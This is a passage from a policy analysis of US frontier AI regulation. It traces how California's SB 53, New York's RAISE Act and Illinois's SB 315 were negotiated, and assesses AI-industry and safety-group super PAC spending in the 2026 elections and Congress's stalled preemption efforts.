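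It is hard to tell who obtained which concession. Wiener's communications director told the Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked to TechNet, a technology trade group. When the newspaper asked who had been involved in individual edits, his office said it could not answer. The record therefore supports the general claim that opposition weakened SB 53, but not that a particular company got the audits removed.

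Newsom's expert group acted partly as a broker between the coalitions, and both sides quoted it. Anthropic's letter of support cited the group's principle of "trust but verify". The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association cited its warning against thresholds based on company size. The group said nothing about liability, which helps to explain why SB 53 left it out. But the group had favoured independent checks, so its advice can't explain the loss of audits.

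Newsom's stated reasons for the 2024 veto also don't fit what he signed a year later. He had criticised SB 1047 for focusing only on the largest models, but SB 53 places its main duties on even fewer companies, since a developer must pass both a computing threshold and a revenue threshold. The trade groups made the same point, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. The two bills differed mostly in how much they demanded. Newsom may therefore have cared more about the burden on large developers than his veto message suggested. He may also have wanted an expert report to support his decision before he signed anything.

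### Who changed sides in California

The most important change was that Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing the previous year's bill. Anthropic also became a public supporter. In its letter, it contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, and said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. If so, Anthropic gave up little by supporting it. A legal duty to disclose could even help a company that already publishes its safety tests, because its rivals could no longer save money by publishing less.

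The state Chamber of Commerce and TechNet moved from opposing SB 1047 to opposing SB 53 unless Wiener amended it further. They thanked him for his earlier changes but asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. They also called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive. Chamber of Progress stayed opposed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final text let the Office of Emergency Services accept federal rules in place of SB 53's incident reporting rules, but only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

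Encode and Economic Security California Action, two of SB 1047's three sponsors, also sponsored SB 53. SB 53's registered supporters included the California Federation of Labor Unions, AI safety organisations, Common Sense Media and several other child-safety groups. The committee's list shows no withdrawals by these groups after amendments removed the audits, but it was prepared within days of those amendments. The Assembly passed the bill by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8.

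### How New York rewrote a law it had already passed

In September 2025, the Public Press suggested that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act might have withstood lobbying better than SB 53. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores had taken the bill through the legislature that June, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed it. The bill required safety plans, gave officials access to most redacted sections, and made developers report incidents that raised the risk of serious harm, even if no harm had occurred.

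A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes changes, called chapter amendments. In December, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that Hochul had proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with nearly the same words as SB 53. City & State New York (2025) describes a stalemate in which Hochul treated the proposal as her best offer and legislators couldn't accept it. Legislative leaders eventually got parts of the proposal strengthened. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December and the amendments on 27 March 2026.

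Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* compares the two versions of the act. The amendments lowered the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million, from $10 million, and the maximum for later ones to $3 million, from $30 million. They also define large developers by revenue instead of computing power, with the same $500 million threshold as California. Enforcement will begin in January 2027.

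The legislators kept a few provisions that California's law lacks. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger. Repeat offenders can still be fined up to three times California's maximum. In her approval memo, Hochul promised a new office to receive the reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and the state's Department of Financial Services received broad power to write further rules. That power may matter more than higher fines, because a future regulator could use it to make the law stricter without a new vote.

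Accounts conflict on whether New York's law requires audits. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the legislature first passed an audit requirement but lost it during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, writes that New York required one audit, when a developer became large enough for the law to cover it. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) finds nothing in New York's law comparable to the annual audits that Illinois later adopted. All three accounts are consistent with New York having no annual audit.

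Hochul said the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She also said that matching California would create a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Her critics suspected she had left the bill on her desk to get as much as possible from both sides, a claim The American Prospect attributed to unnamed sources. The magazine also reported that American Innovators, a group aligned with Andreessen Horowitz, had sent text messages urging New Yorkers to oppose the bill. The messages are evidence of a campaign, but the claim about Hochul's delay remains an allegation, and supporters of the bill had held a fundraiser for her too.

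New York's procedure alone could have produced much of this result. In the worked example, the majority did best when it could send the governor a final bill to sign or veto. But Hochul could reply with her own text, and the legislature then had to negotiate over it or risk a veto. That should move the outcome towards what the governor wants, even if lobbying doesn't change the bargaining range. SB 53, which another large Democratic state had just enacted, gave her a complete text to propose.

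In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes still called the result a victory over millions of dollars in lobbying. His side did gain compared with the alternative of no law, though as a sponsor he had every reason to call it a victory.

### Audits return in Illinois

Illinois began 2026 with two very different proposals. SB 3444 would have protected developers from liability if they met basic transparency requirements. SB 3261 addressed catastrophic risk and, according to Fortune, would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

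After OpenAI testified for SB 3444 in April, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called the bill a contender for the "worst state AI bill of all time". In May, OpenAI told the state Senate that it did not support the bill's liability shield and had not mentioned the shield when it backed the rest of the bill. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces Transformer's account of the change. OpenAI thus denied ever wanting the shield, though SB 3444 could be read as an extreme opening offer, the kind a company later abandons to look reasonable.

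OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed SB 315, which Senate Democrats announced on 13 May. Like the California and New York laws, it requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It also requires them to hire an independent auditor every year.

The bill's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, had previously backed a version with additional rules to protect children. A similar House bill, HB 4705, would have required companies to report safety incidents involving children and keep a child protection plan for chatbots that minors were likely to use. Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*, reports that Edly-Allen switched to SB 315 after negotiators identified "recommendations and red lines". He doesn't say whose red lines they were. Anthropic had supported the House bill, so its objections are unlikely to explain the change.

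This is one of the few documented cases in which legislators kept rules on catastrophic risk and removed rules on present harms from the same proposal. This case alone doesn't prove that one demand displaced the other, because SB 315 was part of a package of eight AI bills and legislators may have preferred to deal with children's safety separately. Child-safety groups could still fairly object that their demands had to wait.

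The audits drew the most criticism. Senate Republican leader John Curran said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards. The audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which represents startups, called them an expensive requirement for companies with few lawyers. His better argument was that AI companies keep growing, so more of them could cross the threshold over time.

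In response, negotiators kept the audits but changed the requirements. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) lists amendments requested by the state's emergency management agency, the non-profit Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. These specified who could be an auditor, what an audit had to cover and how auditors should protect confidential information. They also postponed the compliance deadline until 2028 and clarified that the bill created no civil liability. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, told Capitol News Illinois that he had kept the audits because both specialist firms and large accounting firms could already carry them out.

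The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York.

An auditor under SB 315 checks only whether a company has followed its own safety plan, not whether the plan is good enough or the model is safe. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged that a developer could do everything in its plan and still release something dangerous. The NYU Stern Center adds that some existing plans are too vague to audit. If a company promises only that it "may" ask outside experts for advice, it complies whether or not it asks them.

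Illinois's audits are weaker than those in SB 1047, which would have required an accredited auditor to certify compliance with its rules, including a ban on some releases. They are closer to the audits dropped from SB 53 in 2025, which would have started two years later than Illinois's. Supporters gave up a stricter audit in 2024, failed to get a milder one in 2025, and got a similar one in Illinois in 2026.

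The table compares the four bills. Its second column shows each bill before its final round of concessions, rather than as first drafted, because some tools, such as SB 1047's audits, were added later.

| Bill | Tools before the final concessions | Tools enacted | Supporters | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Safety plans, incident reports, audits, penalties tied to model cost, ban on unreasonably risky releases, new agency | None | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Economic Security California Action | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress, Andreessen Horowitz | Vetoed in September 2024 |
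| SB 53, California | Published safety plans, incident reports, audits from 2030, fines up to $10 million | Published safety plans, incident reports, fines up to $1 million | Encode, Secure AI Project, unions, child-safety groups, Anthropic | Chamber of Progress; TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce unless amended | Signed in September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Safety plans, incident reports, fines up to $30 million | Safety plans, incident reports, fines up to $3 million, new state office | AI safety advocates | American Innovators | Signed in December 2025, rewritten in March 2026 |
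| SB 315, Illinois | Safety plans, incident reports, annual audits | The same, with audits from 2028 | Secure AI, OpenAI, Anthropic | TechNet, NetChoice, Chamber of Progress | Signed in July 2026 |

### Connecticut, Colorado and Utah

Connecticut's governor signed an AI bill, SB 5, although a trade group had asked for a veto. An organised request from industry is evidently not enough to stop a law that the governor prefers to no law. But the group may still have won concessions in the text before it asked for the veto.

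In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) describes as the first comprehensive AI law in the country. The 2024 act addressed present harms and placed duties on companies that build or use AI for important decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance and education.

Existing laws are usually hard to change, but veto players can come to regret a law or learn that it costs more than they expected. Colorado reopened its law after two years, so other states' bargains, including Illinois's audits and California's lack of them, may not be final either.

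In Utah, supporters of an AI safety bill withdrew it. Cases like this are easy to miss because there is no enacted text to compare with the first draft. Companies may not have been the main obstacle in Utah, a Republican state. Trump officials had pressed Republicans in other states over similar bills, and a state legislator may fear a dispute with the White House more than one with a trade group.

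### Pressure, learning or copying?

One possible explanation for these laws is that industry pressure permanently removed liability. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek large penalties and damages when a developer's carelessness led to disaster. None of the three enacted laws does this. They penalize companies for failing to publish, report or keep their promises, and Illinois's legislators explicitly stated that their law created no civil liability.

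The timing also fits Schattschneider's theory about control of the agenda. Liability was the part of SB 1047 that investors and trade groups attacked most, and Wiener left it out of SB 53 before legislators could vote on it. It did not stay off the agenda, though. Liability returned in Illinois in 2026, in the provision on harm to children, and failed again.

The new laws also don't protect developers from ordinary lawsuits. Transformer suggests that published safety plans could help people who sue, because a court could use them to decide what counts as reasonable care. A company that breaks a promise in its plan would have trouble arguing that nobody could have expected better. Advocates may therefore have recovered a little of what they gave up, although no court has yet tested whether the plans can be used this way.

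Another explanation is that advocates learned which demands could pass. Encode and Economic Security California Action had seen SB 1047 pass the legislature before Newsom vetoed it, so they had reason to focus on what a governor would sign. Their next bill followed a report that Newsom had commissioned. Supporters also got more of what they asked for over time. SB 1047 produced nothing, SB 53 lost its audits and 90% of its maximum fine, and SB 315 kept all its main tools.

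New York doesn't fit this pattern well. Nine months after Newsom's veto, its legislators passed a bill with maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, then accepted a tenth of each. They may have asked for more than they expected to get, which is a normal way to bargain, or they may have misjudged what Hochul would accept.

Learning and pressure are also hard to separate, because advocates who learn that a demand can't pass are often learning what their opponents can block. The two explanations differ only in what they predict advocates would do next. If pressure had made advocates give up on audits, they should have left audits out of later bills. In Illinois, they raised the demand again once the prospects improved, as we would expect if they had only postponed it.

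Copying best explains the wording of the three state laws. New York Governor Kathy Hochul's proposal was almost entirely the text of California's SB 53. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement in California, New York and Illinois. Each law has the same $500 million revenue threshold, which California's legislators chose under pressure from opponents there. New York and Illinois copied that concession without having to fight over it.

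Copying laws from state to state could narrow the range of policy tools without much lobbying in the later states. A coalition that wins a concession in the first state gets it again wherever legislators copy the text. OpenAI openly wants the states to converge, and calls the approach "reverse federalism". Kudon used the same idea against Illinois's audits, complaining that they broke the principle of three states following one framework. Uniformity was a convenient argument for an opponent of audits, because they had already been removed from the model text.

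But Illinois copied the framework and added to it. By August 2024, SB 1047 had four of the six policy tools: disclosure, incident reporting, audits and liability. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act kept the first two, and Illinois's SB 315 restored audits. So the set of enacted tools was narrow for less than a year. This is evidence against the claim that pressure in California had permanently closed off audits, though it comes from only one state.

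Several things had changed by the time Illinois acted. OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 while the trade groups opposed it, so legislators could require audits without facing a united industry. Legislators had also heard about Anthropic's Mythos model. SB 315 also required less than SB 1047 would have. Any of these could have made the difference, and one successful bill isn't enough to tell which did.

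Liability is a better candidate than audits for a lasting narrowing of what the laws cover. It was the tool that cost companies the most, it disappeared from all three laws, and the version of SB 315 that companies endorsed did not include it. Even for liability, the cause is uncertain, because Newsom's experts had left it out and the later states copied a law that lacked it. It could have stayed out of New York and Illinois even if nobody there had lobbied against it.

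California was considering outside checks again by September 2026. As introduced, SB 813 would let state-approved private bodies certify developers, who would gain a defence against some lawsuits in return. This would add outside checks but weaken liability, and many safety advocates might find that too large a concession. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct, which would answer much of Curran's complaint about his neighbour. Large developers will already have to pay for annual audits in Illinois from 2028, so a matching rule in California should cost them little extra. If they still resist it, they probably object less to the expense than to what auditors might find or the stricter rules that could follow.

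## Does political money change what lawmakers will accept?

While New York and Illinois were negotiating their laws, AI investors and AI safety advocates were spending heavily on congressional elections. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. Public First started months later to counter it and wants stricter rules. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Each group has a non-profit arm and a network of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

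### Three ways money could work

Political money could help choose who holds office, frighten people who already hold it, or buy access to them.

A group that changes who wins an election also changes what the officeholder wants from a bargain. In the worked example, the governor wanted a law at 3 and the range ran from 0 to 6. The range would shrink to 0–2 if a group helped elect a governor who wanted a law at 1, and widen to 0–8 if it helped elect one who wanted a law at 4.

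Election spending is fairly well documented because super PACs have to report what they spend for or against each federal candidate. In February 2026, Think Big, the Democratic arm of Leading the Future, listed $124,722 of digital advertising about Alex Bores, a candidate in New York, in its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), along with the dates and the company it paid. But these reports may not reveal where the money ended up. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint that Think Big and its Republican counterpart, American Mission, hid their real spending behind shell companies. Even a perfect report couldn't show whether the money changed the result, or whether the loser would have voted differently from the winner in office.

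Threats are much harder to trace. A lawmaker who fears a hostile campaign may never introduce a bill, in which case the group doesn't need to spend anything. In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, Chamon and Kaplan (2013) modeled groups that gain influence by threatening to help a politician's opponent, so the money they spend understates their power. The best evidence that a threat worked would be a lawmaker who dropped a bill or changed a vote after becoming a target, while similar lawmakers who faced no threat did not.

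Some groups make their conditions for support public. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Innovation Council Action planned to score lawmakers on their support for Donald Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to back or oppose. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing lawmakers' votes before and after the group announced its scores.

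Evidence of a group's access might appear in lobbying disclosures, officials' calendars and amendments that match the group's own draft. The text of a bill could change while a lawmaker's preferred law stayed the same, as in Hall and Deardorff's theory.

### How much the networks spent

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First spent more than $63 million, according to a syndicated report NDTV Profit published after the November 2026 election. Public First supplied its own figure.

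Federal Election Commission (FEC) records show less for both. The records cover independent expenditures, meaning money a committee spends for or against a candidate without coordinating with a campaign. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker that uses these records, counts $37.3 million from three committees. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) together show $26.4 million by 1 December from the Democratic and Republican arms of Public First's network. Citation Needed's *Public First* gives an earlier count of $23.3 million.

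| Network | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | The whole network, with no breakdown by committee | NDTV Profit |
| Leading the Future | $37.3 million | Think Big ($18.5 million), American Mission ($16.3 million) and Building the Future ($2.5 million) | Citation Needed |
| Public First | Over $63 million | The group's own total, with no breakdown by committee | NDTV Profit |
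| Public First | $26.4 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC ($18.5 million) and Defending Our Values PAC ($7.9 million) | Transformer |

The FEC totals leave out running costs, state races and most advertising by the non-profit arms. They would not include, for example, the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. They also leave out money that a network passes to an outside committee. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener. Items like these could explain the gaps, but outsiders can't check. Less than half of the spending Public First claims appears in the FEC totals for its two party arms.

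Smaller disagreements seem to come from timing. Outlets report $4.1 million, $4.8 million or $5.2 million for Leading the Future's support of Darline Graham, a Republican who ran for the Senate in South Carolina. About half of the largest figure came from Building the Future, a committee that only began advertising in mid-October, so an early count would miss some of that spending.

### Why win rates mislead

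Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, and 41 of them won (85%), with two of its races still undecided when NDTV Profit reported. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won (59%). Many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats, so its higher win rate is weak evidence that it was much more effective.

Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. It should expect 42 wins even if its money has no effect. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which rewards friendly politicians and improves the group's record. Chamon and Kaplan's model predicts that groups with narrow interests will give mostly to candidates who are going to win easily, and they found this pattern in US House elections from 1984 to 1990.

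A win rate also gives every candidate equal weight, even though Public First's network spent $15 million on Bores and about $263,000 on Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Leading the Future's rate covers only candidates the network supported, so it leaves out the network's most expensive campaign, the one against Bores.

Leading the Future did badly in close races. Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two House candidates, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, also lost, each with more than $500,000 in support from American Mission. White found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided. But that count is a poor guide to Leading the Future's record, because it also reflects more than $64 million in crypto money in one Ohio Senate race and spending by AI groups that want more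 safeguards.

The losses don't show that the money was useless either. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Graham might have lost by more without the money. The swing toward Democrats also hurt Public First, whose Republican arm spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques in Alabama and $857,000 on Scott Singer in Florida, both of whom lost.

Research on elections in general gives a better reason to doubt that late spending changes many results. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact had no average effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. Campaigns could persuade people in primaries, where voters can't choose by party. Most of these experiments tested mail, phone calls and visits, so they are weaker evidence about television ads.

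Both networks concentrated on primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used FEC records and independent race ratings to show that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The analysis was published five days before the election, so it doesn't include any last-minute advertising.

Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public hostility to data centres and AI. According to UA.News, Leading the Future's explanation is that money has more effect in primaries, both on how well known candidates become and on their approach to AI policy. The experiments make the second explanation credible, but both could be true.

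### Bores loses and Wiener wins

Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, was Leading the Future's first target. He ran in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) records $8.16 million spent against him, and Jobs and Democracy PAC reported spending $15.03 million in his favour. Citation Needed lists only $13.2 million for Jobs and Democracy PAC. The vote was in June, so late or amended filings probably explain the difference.

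Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a colleague in the state Assembly. The newsletter HR NEWS (2026) reports the result as 39.1% to 35%, with 85% of the vote counted. Governor Kathy Hochul, former mayor Michael Bloomberg and the retiring congressman all supported Lasher, and a Bloomberg-backed super PAC spent $10 million for him.

Bores, Leading the Future's target, lost by four points even though AI groups spent nearly twice as much for him as against him. If AI money alone had decided the race, he should have won. With Bloomberg's money included, Bores's opponents outspent his supporters by about $18 million to $15 million, and Lasher also had the better-known endorsements. Some observers thought the attacks helped Bores by letting him run as an opponent of the AI industry. The ads could have decided a race this close, but nothing in the record shows that they did.

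The race could still affect other lawmakers. A legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill might conclude that it would bring $8 million in attacks, or $15 million in help. In the worked example, an ally who promised to offset the damage would reduce the 2 points the governor lost by signing a strict law, which would widen the range again, though Bores had such an ally and still lost.

Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat with Public First's help. Citation Needed reports that Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against all candidates, and gives the same figure for its spending against Bores alone. Leading the Future therefore spent little or nothing through its super PACs to stop Wiener, though he had done as much as anyone to pass state AI laws. It may have thought he would win anyway, or decided after the New York race that attacks gave its targets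 too much publicity.

Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's 2024 AI law, also won a House seat. Public First's Democratic arm spent about $600,000 against his Republican opponent. Wiener's and Rutinel's victories are the clearest sign that the election changed who will bargain over AI in Congress, though both might have won without the money.

In a few races, the two networks' spending is hard to explain as a contest over AI policy. Transformer's *OK Senate* shows that both supported Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma. Public First's side spent $808,000 and Leading the Future's spent $474,000. Hern can't satisfy both networks if they ask for opposite votes on preemption, so at least one was probably hoping to gain his goodwill.

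### What voters said about AI

By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and that large majorities opposed building one in their community. But the economy and the state of democracy were the top issues (CBS News, 2026). Most Republicans opposed a local data centre but still voted for Republican candidates.

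Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The polls support a weaker conclusion, that voters dislike data centres, partly because of their effects on the environment and local resources, and that many distrust AI. Someone who opposes a nearby data centre may have no opinion on audits for frontier developers.

Candidates had noticed this mood. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 federal and governors' races in which Democrats or their allies ran ads about holding technology companies accountable, compared with two such ads from 2020 to 2024. The group campaigns against large technology companies, and its count covers much more than AI safety. One of the ads attacked Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger AI rules, also spent $612,000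 against her, more than Leading the Future had spent to help her in the primary.

Voters' anger can therefore weaken a threat from industry. In the worked example, the governor would accept no law above 4 after industry's threat. If voters also took 1 point from the governor for leaving AI unregulated, the governor would lose 4 points instead of 3 without a law, and would accept laws up to 5. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser now at the progressive group Groundwork Collective, expects something similar in Congress. He told NDTV Profit that members would fear being on the wrong side of voters more than they feared pro-AI spending.

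### Lobbyists and access

Lobbying continues between elections and involves far more organisations than the two networks. *Generative Influence*, a Public Citizen report (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), found that 3,570 people lobbied the federal government on AI issues in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022.

They searched House lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres, and counted every lobbyist who reported such work at least once in the year. Nine in ten of the lobbyists counted for 2025 had mentioned AI itself. Because one lobbyist can have many clients, they also counted each lobbyist-client pair. Of the 6,110 pairs in 2025, 82% involved a company or corporate trade group. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Andreessen Horowitz had 42.

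These numbers measure how many people reported some AI work, not how much they did or what they wanted. A hospital lobbyist who mentioned AI once counts the same as someone who spent the year fighting an audit rule. Software and services firms, the largest group, accounted for only 30% of the corporate total. The search also misses lobbyists who described data centres as "energy infrastructure". The report says the surge in lobbying has held back federal regulation, but a count of lobbyists can't show that. The count does show that congressional offices hear from many more people paid by companies than by unions, universities or campaign groups.

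Researchers have better evidence that money brings access. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports a field experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet with some of its members. The members had all donated to campaigns, but the organisation told only some offices, chosen at random, about the donations and described the members to the other offices as constituents. Senior officials, including members of Congress and their top staff, were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when they knew the visitors were donors.

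The random assignment makes this strong evidence about access, but the experiment did not test whether the meetings changed votes. *Money in Exile* (Powell and Grimmer, 2016) found that businesses also seem to value access. When members lost committee seats because their party had lost ground in an election, the industries overseen by the committee cut donations to those members.

The evidence that donations change votes is weaker. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of cases, donations had no significant effect or seemed to work against the donor. *Can Special Interests Buy Congressional Votes?* (Stratmann, 2002), one of the better studies suggesting that donations do affect votes, compared how the same House members voted on a banking question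 in 1991 and 1998. It found that changes in donations went with changes in votes. This comparison rules out the simple explanation that banks gave to members who had always agreed with them, though banks might still have given to members they expected to switch.

Most of this research concerns donations to candidates, which super PACs can't make. A lawmaker who benefits from $1 million in outside advertising probably feels as grateful as one who receives a donation, but these studies didn't test that. They also cover ordinary donations better than threats to spend millions on one race.

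### Has any lawmaker changed position?

The spending trackers and post-election reports don't document any lawmaker who backed an AI bill and then changed sides after attracting this money or a threat of it. In the clearest break with a funder, Byron Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulations that Leading the Future's donors opposed, after the group had spent more than $2 million on ads for him.

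Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat whom Think Big supported with $1.1 million, called for "federal guardrails" after he won. This is less of a break from the network's position, because Leading the Future also says it wants federal rules. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, stressed innovation and competitiveness, which is close to that position. But the report of his statement doesn't mention him ever holding a different view.

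Hochul's rewriting of the RAISE Act, which followed Leading the Future's launch, comes closest to a documented case of political money changing what an official would accept. But she had never publicly committed to the original text, and she had SB 53 as a model. The timing in California fits that explanation even less well, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before Leading the Future existed and signed SB 53 a month after it started.

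Critics reply that the most important effects happen before any vote. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, argued that the Leading the Future network wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether (reported by WIRED and relayed in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*). Bores said in his concession speech that powerful people had "decided they wanted to make me an example". Leading the Future's spending partly fits this account. It put 22% of its reported super PAC money into attacking one candidate, far more than it needed if it only wanted to help its allies.

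Leading the Future says it backs candidates who want a national AI framework, and Public First says it promotes those who want stricter oversight. Public First's description fits some of the candidates it supports. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, co-chairs her party's House commission on AI, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, has introduced legislation on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. Leading the Future's description fits its spending less well, because many of the candidates it backed had little record on AI. It also says it hopes to shape candidates' approach to AI policy, which suggests that it wants to influence people who haven't yet made up their minds.

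Lawmakers' failure to introduce AI bills is weak evidence for the critics, because most wouldn't write one even if nobody threatened them. A drop in new AI bills after Bores's defeat, mainly among lawmakers who feared a primary challenge, would be stronger evidence. But the defeat also made it harder for donors to keep funding such threats. Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said he would not give again. The super PAC still says it will spend in the 2028 campaign.

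## Why has Congress not agreed on a national law?

Under most proposals for a federal AI law, AI companies would follow one national rule instead of a different law in each state, and in exchange, advocates of regulation would get binding federal duties for those companies. Between July 2025 and December 2026, members of Congress and the White House put forward several versions, some without the duties, but Congress enacted none of them.

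### Why either side might refuse

A federal law needs a majority in the House, the president's signature and, for most bills, 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Each party could therefore stop most of the other's bills in 2025 and 2026, and will still be able to when Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027.

Companies would gain more from a federal law that replaced more state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, according to the same analysis.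 Very few dealt with catastrophic risk, so a federal law that replaced only the rules for frontier developers would leave most of the differences between states in place.

Advocates can already get rules from the states, and Illinois showed that a later state can restore something an earlier one gave up. A federal law that ended this process could leave them worse off in a few years, even if it were slightly stricter today. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, said one such bill would turn the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling" (quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

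To see why the exchange is hard, suppose a bill needs votes from legislators close to industry and from legislators close to AI safety advocates. On the earlier scale from 0 to 10, the strictest state has a law at 5, and companies follow it nationwide because they release the same model everywhere. If Congress passes nothing, the rule stays at 5. That is between what the two groups want, so no federal law would be better for both than the existing rule.

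A deal becomes possible if companies value having a single rulebook. If uniform rules are worth 2 points to them, their allies would accept a national law up to just under 7. If the advocates' side counts the loss of future state laws as a 1-point loss, it would accept anything above 6. A law could then pass only between 6 and 7, which is stricter than anything the states have enacted. The early Republican offers were much less strict than that.

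### Preemption with little in return

In 2025, Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill, with no federal safety duties to replace those laws. State officials from both parties, child-safety groups, unions and AI safety advocates opposed the moratorium. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

Some of the 99 senators who voted against the moratorium may still support some form of preemption. Once the moratorium was clearly going to lose, its supporters had little reason to be seen voting for it. A senator who rejected a ten-year preemption without federal rules might accept a three-year one that included them.

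Republicans tried again that November, circulating new preemption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Sponsors of unpopular clauses favour the defence bill because Congress passes one every year and few members want to vote against the whole bill.

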